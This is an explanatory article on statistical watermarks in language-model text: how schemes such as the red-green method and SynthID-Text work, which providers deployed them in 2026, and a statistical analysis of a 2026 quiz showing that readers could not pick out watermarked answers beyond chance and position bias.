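# Can readers detect text watermarks? What quizzes and reader experiments show about watermarked and AI-generated text

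## How a text watermark works and what it leaves for a reader to notice

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its choice of words so that someone with a secret number, the watermark key, can later check whether a text came from that model. A program called a detector uses the key to score how well the text fits the pattern. The words are ordinary, and nothing on the page looks unusual. It is an open question whether people without the key can pick out watermarked text just by reading it.

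On 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect, requiring providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its new Claude models would watermark all the text they write, and assured users that readers would see no difference. Many users did not believe the assurance. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes press reports of cancelled subscriptions and a supposed watermark remover that collected more than ten thousand stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

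Noticing a watermark is different from noticing AI writing, because text from a language model may have recognisable habits of phrasing with or without a watermark. A watermark is imperceptible if readers cannot notice it, detectable if the key holder can find it, and robust if it survives editing. An imperceptible watermark can be easy to detect or nearly useless, depending on how the scheme affects word choice.

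### How a model picks the next token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_i e^{l_i}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again.

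Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about the day's weather that breaks off after "cold and". The model gives "overcast" and "grey" a good chance of coming next, and "sugary" almost none. Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6, "grey" has 0.4, and everything else is negligible. Ordinary sampling takes a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "overcast" if the number is below 0.6 and "grey" otherwise. Most readers would not care which of the two words they got.

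Entropy measures how open the choice of the next token is. After "2 + 2 =", one token has nearly all the probability, so there is no real choice. The watermarks described here work by influencing which token is drawn, so they can't mark a step like this. They are therefore weak on code and short factual answers.

### The red-green watermark

The best-known scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. For each new token the software does the following:

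1. It feeds the previous token, together with the key, into a hash function, which turns them into a seed for a random number generator.
2. With that seed it colours a fraction γ (gamma) of the vocabulary green and the rest red.
3. It adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by $e^δ$, which is about 7.4 at δ = 2. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, the weights become 0.4 × 7.4 and 0.6, and the probability of "grey" rises from 0.40 to 0.83. If the colours are swapped, the probability of "overcast" rises from 0.60 to 0.92. If both words have the same colour, their probabilities stay the same.

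The boost has little effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token. A red token with probability 0.999 still has a probability of about 0.993 after every other token is boosted. The model will therefore still almost always write "Obama" after "Barack", even when "Obama" is red. A simpler version of the scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe first, bans red tokens and would sometimes forbid "Obama" there.

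The detector does not need the language model. It repeats steps 1 and 2 for every token in a passage, counts the green ones, and asks how far the count exceeds what chance would give. For a passage of $T$ tokens,

$$z = \frac{\text{green count} - γT}{\sqrt{T\,γ(1-γ)}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the expected number. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in text written without knowledge of the green lists.

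With γ = 0.25, consider watermarked passages in which 45% of the tokens are green. A 200-token passage has 90 green tokens where chance would give 50. The standard deviation is about 6.1, so z is about 6.5. A 25-token passage has about 11 green tokens where chance would give about 6, and z is only about 2.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z > 4, which an unwatermarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. The 200-token passage easily exceeds that threshold, but the 25-token passage falls short, and roughly one in a hundred unwatermarked passages of that length would score at least 2.3.

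For a fixed share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length. At 45% green, the passage reaches z = 4 at 75 tokens. Editing lowers the share, which sharply increases the length needed for detection. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for this length. By that formula, a text that is 30% green needs about 1,200 tokens. In the paper's experiment, volunteers rewrote watermarked text to remove the mark, and the detector then needed about 800 tokens on average, at a stricter threshold of one false alarm in 100,000.

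The size of the boost affects detection as much as length does. In the original experiments, which used 200-token passages and a green list of a quarter of the vocabulary, the detector found 73% of watermarked passages with a boost of δ = 1, 99.4% at δ = 2 and all of them at δ = 5. Most of the misses at δ = 2 were low-entropy texts. One, a hockey report prompted with a run of formatted times and dates, scored only z = 2.4.

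A reader cannot do this counting because the colours depend on the key. They also change with the preceding token, so the same word may be green in one sentence and red in the next.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's scheme, draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and uses the key to choose among them. It has no green list and adds nothing to the logits. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) call the sampling procedure Tournament sampling in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*.

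The software hashes the last four tokens together with the key to get a seed. From the seed it computes random-looking scores for every token in the vocabulary, each 0 or 1, with one score for each round of the tournament. It then draws candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter many times. In the first round, the software pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher first score from each pair, using a coin flip to settle ties. It pairs the survivors again and compares their second scores, and so on until one token remains, which becomes the next token of the text. Three rounds need eight candidates. The published experiments mostly use thirty rounds, and in that case the software can calculate the outcome without drawing every candidate.

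Every candidate comes from the model's own distribution, so the tournament can only pick a word the model could have written without it. The detector recomputes the scores of the tokens in a passage and averages them. Text written without the key averages about 0.5, and watermarked text averages more because winning tokens tend to have high scores.

A procedure that favours some tokens need not change how often words appear, as an example with one round and two candidates shows. The software draws each candidate from "overcast", with probability 0.6, and "grey", with probability 0.4. Both candidates are "overcast" with probability 0.36, both are "grey" with probability 0.16, and they differ with probability 0.48. The scores matter only when the candidates differ.

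| Keyed scores | How often this happens across keys | Chance of "overcast" | Chance of "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "overcast" 1, "grey" 0 | 1/4 | 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84 | 0.16 |
| "overcast" 0, "grey" 1 | 1/4 | 0.36 | 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64 |
| equal scores | 1/2 | 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60 | 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 |
| **average over keys** | | **0.60** | **0.40** |

A particular pair of scores can change the probabilities a lot, but averaged over the scores they are still exactly 0.6 and 0.4. This is because when two different candidates are compared, each is equally likely to have the better score. On average, a word of probability $p$ therefore wins with probability $p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2p(1-p) = p$. The same holds in every round, since each round starts from the probabilities the previous one left.

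The key holder still gets some evidence from each token. In this example, the chosen token has score 1 with probability 0.62, compared with 0.50 for a token chosen without the key. A single score proves nothing, but the evidence adds up over hundreds of tokens with thirty scores each.

### What one passage tells a reader without the key

A watermark with this property is called non-distortionary, meaning that, averaged over keys, it leaves the probability of each text unchanged. Dathathri and colleagues distinguish weaker and stronger forms, and the calculation above establishes the weakest, which concerns a single token. To extend the guarantee to a whole passage, SynthID-Text skips the watermark at any step whose four-token context it has already used in that response. Without this rule, a repeated context would produce the same seed and so the same preference for the next word, which can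 push a text into repeating loops that a reader could well notice.

For a reader the consequence is stronger than "hard to notice". Imagine an ideal reader who knows the model perfectly and can compute the exact probability of every text it might write, but does not have the key. Bayes' rule says how that reader should update on seeing a passage:

$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{passage} \mid \text{watermarked})}{P(\text{passage} \mid \text{not watermarked})}$$

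Under a non-distortionary scheme the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1, and the odds do not move. If half the passages in a pile are watermarked, the ideal reader is at fifty-fifty before reading one and at fifty-fifty afterwards. A human reader has less information than the ideal one and cannot do better except by luck. Practice does not help either, nor does an ear for prose, because the passage contains no evidence to find. Anyone who takes a quiz of the sort that circulated in 2026, which asked readers to find the watermarked answer, faces this problem if the watermark is non-distortionary and the passages are otherwise alike. (The argument treats the hash function's output as random, a standard assumption in cryptography.)

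Measurements on the public version of SynthID-Text fit the theory, at least for prose. Nemecek and colleagues ran it on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 open-ended questions. For each question they generated a watermarked answer, an unwatermarked answer from the same random seed, and a second unwatermarked answer from a different seed. They compared the answers' perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model. The watermark lowered perplexity by 0.3% on both models, while changing only the seed changed it by 0.0% on Gemma and raised it by 1.5% on Llama. A language model acting as judge preferred the watermarked answer 50.1% and 51.5% of the time, within the 45–55% range that the researchers had set in advance as a tie. Because the judge was a model, its preferences are only indirect evidence about human readers.

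On programming problems, 25% to 31% of the samples were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark, so neither readers nor detectors could tell them apart.

In the same experiment, the detector found only 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400 tokens, with a 1% false-positive rate. On code, its results were close to guessing. So a watermark that readers don't notice isn't necessarily strong, since they wouldn't notice a very weak one either.

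### Where the guarantee stops

The proof averages over keys, but a provider uses one key, or a few, for many texts. This makes no difference to a reader who has a single passage and doesn't know the key, but it can matter to someone who collects many passages.

The clearest effect is on variety. Suppose a model answers the same question twenty times, and each time the same words lead up to a choice between "overcast" and "grey". Without a watermark, "overcast" appears about twelve times and "grey" about eight. With a fixed key, the two words get the same scores each time, and after thirty rounds one of them has usually taken most of the probability. A reader might then see "overcast" nineteen times, or "grey" nineteen times. The average across all possible keys is still 0.6 and 0.4, but the reader sees text produced with only one key.

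Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this loss of diversity between responses in the configuration they recommend. Their software can reduce it by also remembering the contexts used in earlier responses and skipping the watermark when they recur, but this weakens detection and requires more computation. Gumbel-max, an older non-distortionary method based on a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reduces diversity further. The keyed numbers completely determine the next token, so identical prompts tend to yield identical answers. Even then, sameness would be a poor clue by itself, because a model also repeats itself when its temperature, the setting that controls how freely it samples, is low. An observer would need unwatermarked answers from the same model at the same settings for comparison.

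OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, is partly a response to this problem. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) explains how it works. The software sorts the vocabulary into blocks, gives the blocks keyed random scores, and favours high-scoring blocks only as far as a fixed share of the step's entropy allows. Some randomness remains even when the key is fixed, and each token keeps its original probability on average. This makes the watermark harder for the detector to find. In an unedited text of $n$ tokens, let Δ be the probability that the model picks something other than its most likely token. As $n$ grows, a detector for Gumbel-max can succeed as long as Δ shrinks more slowly than $1/n$. For basic textGrain, Δ has to shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is a much stricter condition for predictable text.

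Results with a single key can also differ slightly from the average in a particular experiment. Nemecek and colleagues found that Llama's watermarked programs passed their tests 60.7% of the time, against 63.8% for unwatermarked ones, a gap larger than sampling error. They found no such gap on Gemma. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees nothing about any one key, but it is a reason to measure a deployed system as well as rely on the proof.

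Other settings give up the guarantee to make the watermark easier to detect. SynthID-Text has a distortionary mode in which more than two candidates compete in each match. With three candidates in the weather example, the average probability of "overcast" falls from 0.600 to 0.588, and the less likely word becomes slightly more likely.

The red-green scheme is distortionary too. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the average probability of "overcast" is about 0.579. Nobody could notice a shift of two percentage points at one word, but the shift is systematic, recurs wherever the model has a choice, and grows with the boost. At δ = 5, a green token's weight rises by a factor of about 148, and the model will choose a less likely green word over a likelier red one almost every time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues say that a stronger watermark may distort the text. A reader of heavily boosted text might notice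 strained word choices or a drop in fluency, but would not see the green list and might well blame a bad model.

Some red-green watermarks are easier to notice than others. If the green list depends only on the previous token, anyone with enough text can find which words follow a given word unusually often and recover part of the list. Another variant uses one fixed green list, which makes the same words more common in every text and could come to look like a quirk of style. Both effects take a large collection of text to see, so a reader with one paragraph cannot use them.

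The argument that a reader has nothing to notice applies to a deployed product only if its watermark runs in a non-distortionary configuration. Anthropic states that its watermark changes only the source of the randomness. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check which configuration or strength Claude uses, because Anthropic has not released matched answers with and without the watermark and users cannot switch it off.

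### Hidden characters and stylistic tells

People who look for a watermark often look for something else, such as hidden characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some that take up no visible space, and a program can insert them into finished text as a mark. Readers cannot see them, but any software that lists the characters in a text will find them without a key. In 2025 users found invisible Unicode characters in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI described as a by-product of training. Statistical watermarks like SynthID-Text add no characters. Anthropic says the same of Claude. Outsiders can test this claim on Claude itself, and according to Nemecek and colleagues it is correct.

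Readers might also notice stylistic tells, which are habits of wording or structure that they associate with AI writing. Anthropic names two, the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and frequent use of the word "quietly". Commercial AI-detection software looks for such patterns because its makers do not have the watermark key. Tells come from the model's training and are already in the probabilities before any watermark affects the draw. On average, a non-distortionary watermark does not change how often they appear. Someone who has learned to spot them may therefore be good at telling AI writing from human writing but have no advantage in telling watermarked from unwatermarked answers by the same model.

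### Which systems carry a watermark in late 2026

Google has used SynthID-Text, in its non-distortionary configuration, to watermark Gemini's responses since 2024. In earlier tests, users and paid raters showed no preference between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The method is open source, and Google points developers to an implementation in the Hugging Face Transformers library, so anyone can produce both kinds of text from the same open model.

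Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic adopted it to comply with the AI Act and the accompanying EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which it signed in July 2026. It applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists support in every model from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2, including models released before the August deadline. Some older models, such as Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not watermark text reliably if the user changes the sampling settings. Detection is in private preview for selected companies and for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and similar groups, so ordinary readers have no public tool for checking a passage they suspect.

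Axios warned in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that press offices that use Claude only to tidy a human draft could add an AI watermark to it. Anthropic says the watermark attaches only to words Claude chooses, so a light proofread may leave too little of it to detect. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

OpenAI followed later with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, which set out a phased plan that gives researchers access to the detector first. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reported that the invisible watermark would cover text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, while developers using OpenAI's programming interface could opt in. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words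 change*, reported that the EU launch was "within weeks" and that the detector's success rate on 200-token passages, at a 1% false-positive target, was about 80%, falling to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

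## The 2026 quiz that asked readers to find the watermarked answer

In theory, readers can only guess which of several answers carries a non-distortionary watermark. In August 2026 Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI, published a quiz that let anyone try. He hoped it would persuade the many people that month who were not convinced by the mathematics.

One prominent critic, John Gruber, who runs the technology site Daring Fireball, objected in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" is close to "He jumped at the opportunity", but a careful writer has a reason to prefer one. Gruber wants a model to pick the best word every time and accepts compromises only for speed and cost, because those compromises serve the user.

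Goedecke, in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, had already answered this kind of worry by pointing out that an ordinary model also makes these choices at random. The quiz tested that argument in practice. If the watermark forced odd words on the model, people who saw the answers side by side should sometimes be able to spot the watermarked one.

### How the quiz worked

The quiz has ten questions. Each shows three prose answers to the same prompt, labelled A, B and C, and asks which one is watermarked. Goedecke generated the thirty answers with Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 and applied SynthID-Text to one answer in each set. Takers see their score only after the tenth question.

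Goedecke gave each score from 0 to 10 its own results page and counted the visitors to each page with ordinary web analytics, without recording anyone's answers. In *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, he admits that anyone could fake the numbers, but considers the method good enough for a casual test. It also misses anyone who quit before the tenth question, and Goedecke finds that this type of analytics overlooks more than half of the technical visitors to his own blog. These gaps would not distort the average as long as low and high scorers were missed at the same rate.

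In his post, he does not give the sampling settings or say whether the watermark ran in its non-distortionary configuration. In the distortionary configuration, the watermark could in theory cause a small difference between the answers.

### The two score tables

A person who guesses has a one-in-three chance on each question. The probability of getting exactly $k$ right out of ten is

$$P(k) = \binom{10}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^k\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10-k}$$

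Readers who guess score 3.33 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac23} \approx 1.49$. About 82% of them score between 2 and 5.

Goedecke published the results of two runs on 21 August. The table compares them with the numbers expected from pure guessing in groups of the same size.

| Score | First run (278 people) | Guessing predicts | After reshuffling (73 people) | Guessing predicts |
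|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4.8 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 15 | 24.1 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 36 | 54.2 | 14 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 64 | 72.3 | 21 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 54 | 63.3 | 20 | 16.6 |
| 5 | 39 | 38.0 | 11 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 51 | 15.8 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 10 | 4.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| **Mean** | **3.92** | **3.33** | **3.40** | **3.33** |

The scores from the first run don't look like guessing. If all 278 people had guessed, the expected average would be 3.33, with a standard error of about 0.09 (1.49 divided by the square root of 278). The actual average was 0.59 higher, which is more than six standard errors. Most of the difference is in the number of people who scored 6. There were 51, compared with about 16 expected from guessing.

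Goedecke traced the spike in scores of 6 to his answer key. The watermarked answer was option A in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always clicked the first answer scored 6. The spike disappeared after he reshuffled the options. The 73 people who took the new version averaged 3.40, well within one standard error (0.17) of the score expected from guessing. Goedecke concluded that people were "just guessing randomly".

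### Position bias

Position bias is the habit of choosing an option because of where it appears, and the first run gives a rough measure of it. Suppose some visitors chose A all ten times and everyone else guessed evenly. About 37 always-A visitors, plus the even guessers who scored 6 by chance, would account for the 51 scores of 6, but the average would be only 3.69. Reaching the actual average of 3.92 would take about 61 always-A visitors, but only 51 people scored 6. Other visitors must therefore have favoured A some of the time.

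In gfysfm's Hacker News thread *Guess which of these LLM outputs is watermarked*, one quiz taker described answering five questions, giving up, and pressing A until the end. Another said that "a lot of us" had done much the same.

It is simpler to ignore who did what and look at the share of all clicks that went to A. Call it $a$, and assume that nobody could recognise the watermark and that the remaining clicks were split evenly between B and C. With A correct six times in ten, the expected score is

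$$6a + 4 \cdot \frac{1-a}{2} = 2 + 4a$$

An average of 3.92 gives $a = 0.48$. Visitors to the first version, then, chose A nearly half the time, instead of a third.

After the reshuffle, according to Goedecke, always choosing A earns a score of 4, so A was correct four times. The expected score becomes

$$4a + 6 \cdot \frac{1-a}{2} = 3 + a$$

If later visitors clicked like the first ones, they should average about 3.48, while even guessing would give 3.33. The 73 people averaged 3.40. That result is as compatible with a strong preference for A as with even guessing, because the group is too small to separate the two averages.

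The reshuffle reduced the problem but could not remove it, because ten does not divide evenly by three. The most even arrangement of ten answers over three options is four, three and three, so people who favour the option with four will still score above chance. The original slip was not especially unlucky, since placing ten watermarked answers at random puts six or more under the same letter about 23% of the time. The better fix is to draw a new random order for every visitor. Any strategy that ignores the text then earns 3.33 on average, however strongly people prefer the first answer.

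### What 4,700 responses add

Goedecke later updated his post, after the quiz had collected about 4,700 responses with an average of 3.44. That is only about a tenth of a point above the 3.33 expected from random guessing, but unlike in the smaller run, the sample is large enough to distinguish the average from chance. The standard error is about 0.022, so the average is roughly 4.9 standard errors above 3.33. Random guessing would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries, so the visitors were not all guessing at random.

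Goedecke suspects that visitors who chose A every time raised the average, and the arithmetic makes this plausible. Choosing A every time gives a score of 4, which is 0.67 above chance. About 16% of visitors, or 750 people, would have to do this to raise the overall average by 0.107.

The post doesn't make clear whether the 4,700 visitors include the 278 from the faulty first run. If they do, fewer visitors clicking A throughout are needed to explain the later scores. Over the whole quiz, visitors gave about 500 more right answers than expected from guessing, and about 163 of those came from the first run. The other 4,400 or so visitors would then have averaged 3.41, which could be explained by about 11% of them clicking A throughout. Visitors would have chosen A 41% to 44% of the time, slightly less than the 48% in the first run. The habit of choosing A, which was clearest when the answer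 key happened to favor it, therefore roughly predicts the later average too.

Other explanations also fit the average of 3.44, though. Readers would reach it if they recognised 1.6% of the watermarked answers and guessed at random on the rest. Pure guessing would also produce it if the data included 75 extra visits to the results page for a perfect score, by people who had seen the answers or typed in the address.

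Goedecke could separate these possibilities with each visitor's ten choices, but not with the total scores alone. If visitors merely favor A and choose it 44% of the time, they get 44% right when the watermarked answer is A and only 28% right when it is B or C. Recognizing the watermark would raise both figures above a third. Goedecke could also use the individual choices to exclude anyone who clicked A ten times in a row.

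The update reports only the average of the 4,700 scores. The full list would have helped a little, because if 16% of visitors always chose A, the share of 4s would rise from 23% to about 35%. The 73-person run does not settle the question either. It had 20 scores of 4, when we would expect about 17 if everyone guessed evenly and about 26 if 16% always chose A and the rest guessed. Even a full table would not reveal people who read for a while and then switched to A.

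Goedecke's headline claim that people can't identify AI watermarks still holds in practice. Even if all of the excess came from skill, the average visitor would gain one extra right answer in about nine attempts at the whole quiz.

### Scores of 7 and 8

Several people in the thread thought they had worked out how to find the watermarked answer. One scored 7 and said there were "signs that tipped me off". Another scored 8 and found the task harder than expected. Other commenters told them they had probably been lucky, and one joked that the person with 8 had a publishable paper.

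Luck is the more likely explanation. Adding the formula's results for 7, 8, 9 and 10 gives a probability of 1,161 in 59,049, or about 2%. In a group of 4,700 guessers, about 90 will get 7 or more, and about 16 will get 8 or more. Each of them has spent ten questions looking for differences between the passages and will remember some that seemed to work. About 80 guessers will score zero, like the commenter who wondered what their 0 out of 10 meant.

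Other readers in the thread had less successful theories. One noticed that in almost every set, two answers began with nearly the same sentence while the third had a different key word. Choosing by that pattern every time, this reader got 2 out of 10. Goedecke confirmed the pattern, but it arises even without a watermark. When a model answers the same prompt three times, the first few tokens are often so probable that the answers match until the first point where several words are likely. A non-distortionary watermark preserves the model's probabilities, so the watermarked answer is the odd one out a third of the time. Another reader chose the passages that seemed to jump between common and rare words, and got 3 out of 10.

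Readers who think they have found a clue can check it by writing the rule down and applying it to ten new questions. Someone who got 7 or more right by guessing has only a 2% chance of doing so again.

Scores slightly above average are even weaker evidence. People who scored 4 read that they had done "slightly better than random chance". A score of 4 is above the average for guessing, but 44% of people who guess get 4 or more.

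The faulty answer key can account for the high scores in the first run. Thirteen of the 278 people scored 7 or more, while guessing evenly among the answers predicts five or six. But the key gave the average visitor a 39% chance on each question, and at that rate about 14 people should score that high. After the reshuffle, one of 73 people did, close to the 1.4 that guessing predicts.

Real skill would show most clearly in the highest scores, but none of the 351 people in the two published runs got 9 or 10. *Readers spot AI writing 64% of the time* reports on a different quiz, which asked whether a human or a machine wrote a passage. Readers got perfect scores in 18 of its 142 completed ten-question rounds, when guessing would give 0.14, so some of them evidently had useful clues.

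### What the takers complained about

The most common complaint was that the quiz gave no feedback until readers had compared thirty passages. Several left after one or two questions. One reader asked for the result after every question, to recognise patterns and improve. Others replied that teaching people during the test would spoil the measurement, and one of them said a version with practice rounds would be a different experiment. Goedecke agreed that the wait was annoying but kept it because immediate results would give him "much worse signal".

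The passages were also long, and readers generally found them dull. One compared them to the reading section of the SAT, the American college admission test. Another pointed out that the passages had to be long for the watermark to work. A reader who would have preferred commented code said that the prose made their eyes glaze over and that they ended up entering random answers to get to the results.

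Three people thought each question had only two options. One of them noticed the third at question 8 and finished with 1 out of 10. Missing the third option is another source of position bias. Someone who never considers C and picks evenly between A and B scores 3.5 on average if the watermarked answers are divided four, three and three among A, B and C. A reader on a phone accidentally selected answers by touching the screen to scroll, and after a few of these tapped through to the end.

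Hurried clicks carry no information about the watermark, so they pull the average toward chance and can hide whatever ability the careful readers had. If half of all answers came from people who weren't really reading, a true recognition rate of 3% among the rest would appear as 1.5% overall. The quiz does not show how large the careless share was. Some people who say they tried hard also scored 3, but a few comments can't replace a record of how long each person spent on each question.

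### Was the quiz pointless?

Some commenters compared the quiz to showing people three hash outputs and asking which input had ended in "q". They reasoned that hash outputs look random to anyone without extra information, so the answer follows from the mathematics and a survey adds nothing. One commenter offered a stricter comparison, in which one of three strings is a keyed hash and the reader doesn't have the key. Another argued that noticing a drop in quality would amount to breaking the cryptography behind the watermark.

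The comparison is right about an ideal system and a single passage, but it leaves out the steps between the hash and the finished text. The software must use the hash to choose among the model's tokens in a non-distortionary configuration, and skip the watermark when a context repeats. The quiz maker must produce all three answers with the same settings. A mistake in any of these steps can make the watermarked answer different even if the hash function is perfect. A commenter in the thread made a milder form of this point, doubting that the cryptographic property survives once the random numbers are used to select tokens.

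The guarantee also doesn't cover someone who can query the model repeatedly. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes tests that use many queries to look for preferences that depend on the preceding tokens. The test for SynthID-Text, run on the open model Gemma-7B, detected the watermark without the key, with a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no watermark.) The test found no watermark in Gemini 1.5 Flash through Google's API, which is consistent with Google's statement that it watermarks only the web and app versions. These tests don't help someone who has only three passages and can't request more, but they show that "undetectable without the key" is too strong as a general claim.

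There is also evidence that watermark detectors can depart from their theory, though it doesn't show that readers can notice a watermark. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, checked how often detectors flag text that has no watermark. Many schemes guarantee a low rate of false alarms only as an average over all possible keys, but a provider uses one key. In one example, 90% of keys never raise a false alarm and 10% do so for one text in ten. The average is 1%, but a provider with one of the bad keys has a rate of 10%. SynthID's detector has a different problem. Its makers set the threshold on sample texts, so the rate can change when the texts do. At an advertised rate of 1%, it exceeded the limit on Python code for every key that Dao and colleagues tried. These results are a good reason not to treat a proof as a test of the software.

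The quiz could have caught a crude failure. If the watermark had produced a strained word or a broken sentence that readers recognised in one question out of ten, the average score would have been about 4.0. In the 73-person run it was 3.40, more than three standard errors lower. However, the quiz tested only Goedecke's own setup, with answers from Qwen, so it could not have found a mistake in Claude. Nemecek and colleagues distinguish evidence about a family of watermarks from evidence about a particular deployment, and the quiz provides the first kind.

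The strength of the quiz's watermark also matters, because nobody could notice a very faint one. A reader in the thread quoted a line from the site, "Weighted mean detector score 0.5307", and asked if this meant a 53% chance that the passage was watermarked. It does not, because unwatermarked text already scores about 0.5 on this scale. *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* (2026) shows why a single tournament round with two candidates can raise the average to at most 0.75, and by less whenever both candidates are the same word. A score of 0.53 can still be strong evidence of a watermark. A 200-token passage with thirty scores per token has 6,000 scores. If the weighting is ignored and the scores are treated as independent, their average in unwatermarked text has a standard deviation of about 0.006, so 0.5307 would be nearly five standard deviations above 0.5. The commenter did not say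 how long the passage was or which of the three it was.

The other defence of the quiz is that many people were worried about quality, and a proof about averages over keys does not reassure everyone. A commenter thought the quiz was probably meant to address this worry, and Goedecke says he hopes it will work as a "persuasive tool". It persuaded at least one reader, who found all three answers in the first set equally tortured and stopped there.

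Goedecke's quiz also avoids one objection to the earlier evidence. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* argues that a thumbs-up from someone who asked a chatbot a question is a poor measure of good writing. The quiz asks people which passage is different, not whether they like it, and people who care about word choice can use everything they know.

The quiz is less useful against critics who think watermarking can do harm that readers don't notice. When one commenter wrote that watermarking doesn't perceptibly affect quality, another answered, "no not perceptibly but it does". Failing to pick out the watermarked answer shows only that any loss in quality was too small for these readers to use as a clue. The person who found the first set tortured had considered a more direct test, ranking the three answers from best to worst to see whether the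 watermarked ones came lower than expected by chance.

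## Choosing the question and preparing the passages

A lopsided answer key raised the average score in Goedecke's quiz by more than half a point, although probably nobody had recognised a watermark. Other mistakes in preparing a test can distort the results as much and are harder to find afterwards, because the scores look normal. The most basic mistake is failing to make clear which question readers are answering.

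### Four questions a test can ask

Someone who wants to know whether readers can "spot the watermark" may have any of four questions in mind. Each needs its own comparison.

| Question | Texts to compare | Result if readers have nothing to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Which text is watermarked? | Answers by one model to one prompt, at the same settings, with the watermark on in one of them | 1/2 right with two options, 1/3 with three |
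| Which text is better? | The same kind of pair | No right answer; each side wins equally often once ties are set aside |
| Which words did the watermark alter? | Texts that a program edited to add a watermark, mixed with unedited ones | Highlighted words are insertions only as often as words in general are |
| Which text is by AI? | AI and human writing of the same kind, length and subject | 1/2 right in pairs |

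A quiz that asks which text is watermarked needs unwatermarked text from the same model for comparison. A commenter in gfysfm's thread had seen Claude write that an estimate had some "slop", where "slack" seemed the right word, and attributed this to the watermark. That may be right, but models also make odd word choices without a watermark, and engineers do use "slop" to mean spare room. Without the comparison, readers can't tell whether such words become more common when the watermark is on.

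A forced-choice test, in which the reader must pick one of several passages, is better than showing one passage at a time and asking for a yes or no. The forced-choice test has a known chance level. Scores on a yes-or-no test depend on how suspicious readers are as well as on their skill, because a reader who always says yes gets every watermarked passage right.

The question about quality should allow ties. In *TextSeal*, a paper on Meta's watermark, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) let annotators prefer either answer or call both equally good or equally bad. When readers are asked which text is watermarked, a "can't tell" button would mean their scores were not comparable, because cautious readers would press it and bold ones would guess.

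It makes sense to ask readers which words a watermark changed only if it was added to a finished text. Chang, Krishna and colleagues (2024) tested such a method in *POSTMARK*. Software chooses words from a secret table, and a second language model rewrites the text to include them. The researchers gave two annotators 20 watermarked and 20 unwatermarked texts, mixed together, and asked them to highlight words that seemed out of place. The annotators found only 3% of the inserted words, and the researchers concluded that people cannot pinpoint them.

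Of the words readers highlighted, 46% were insertions. At the paper's main setting, words from the table make up at most about a ninth of a watermarked text, so random highlighting would have done much worse. Part of the advantage is trivial, because the method never inserts words like "the", which nobody would highlight. Still, a test like this should report both how many insertions readers found and how often their guesses were right, because the paper's combined score, 0.06 out of 1, doesn't show the difference.

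Passages with SynthID-Text or red-green watermarks contain no changed words to highlight, because the software chooses each word as the model writes and there is no earlier version of the text.

### What happens when the questions mix

Readers who don't know what a watermark looks like will answer an easier question instead. One commenter in the thread found all the passages terribly written. The person who scored 8 thought the task would have been nearly impossible if the passages had first gone through a "humanizer", a tool that makes AI text sound human. That suggests this reader was looking for signs of AI writing, which all thirty passages could contain.

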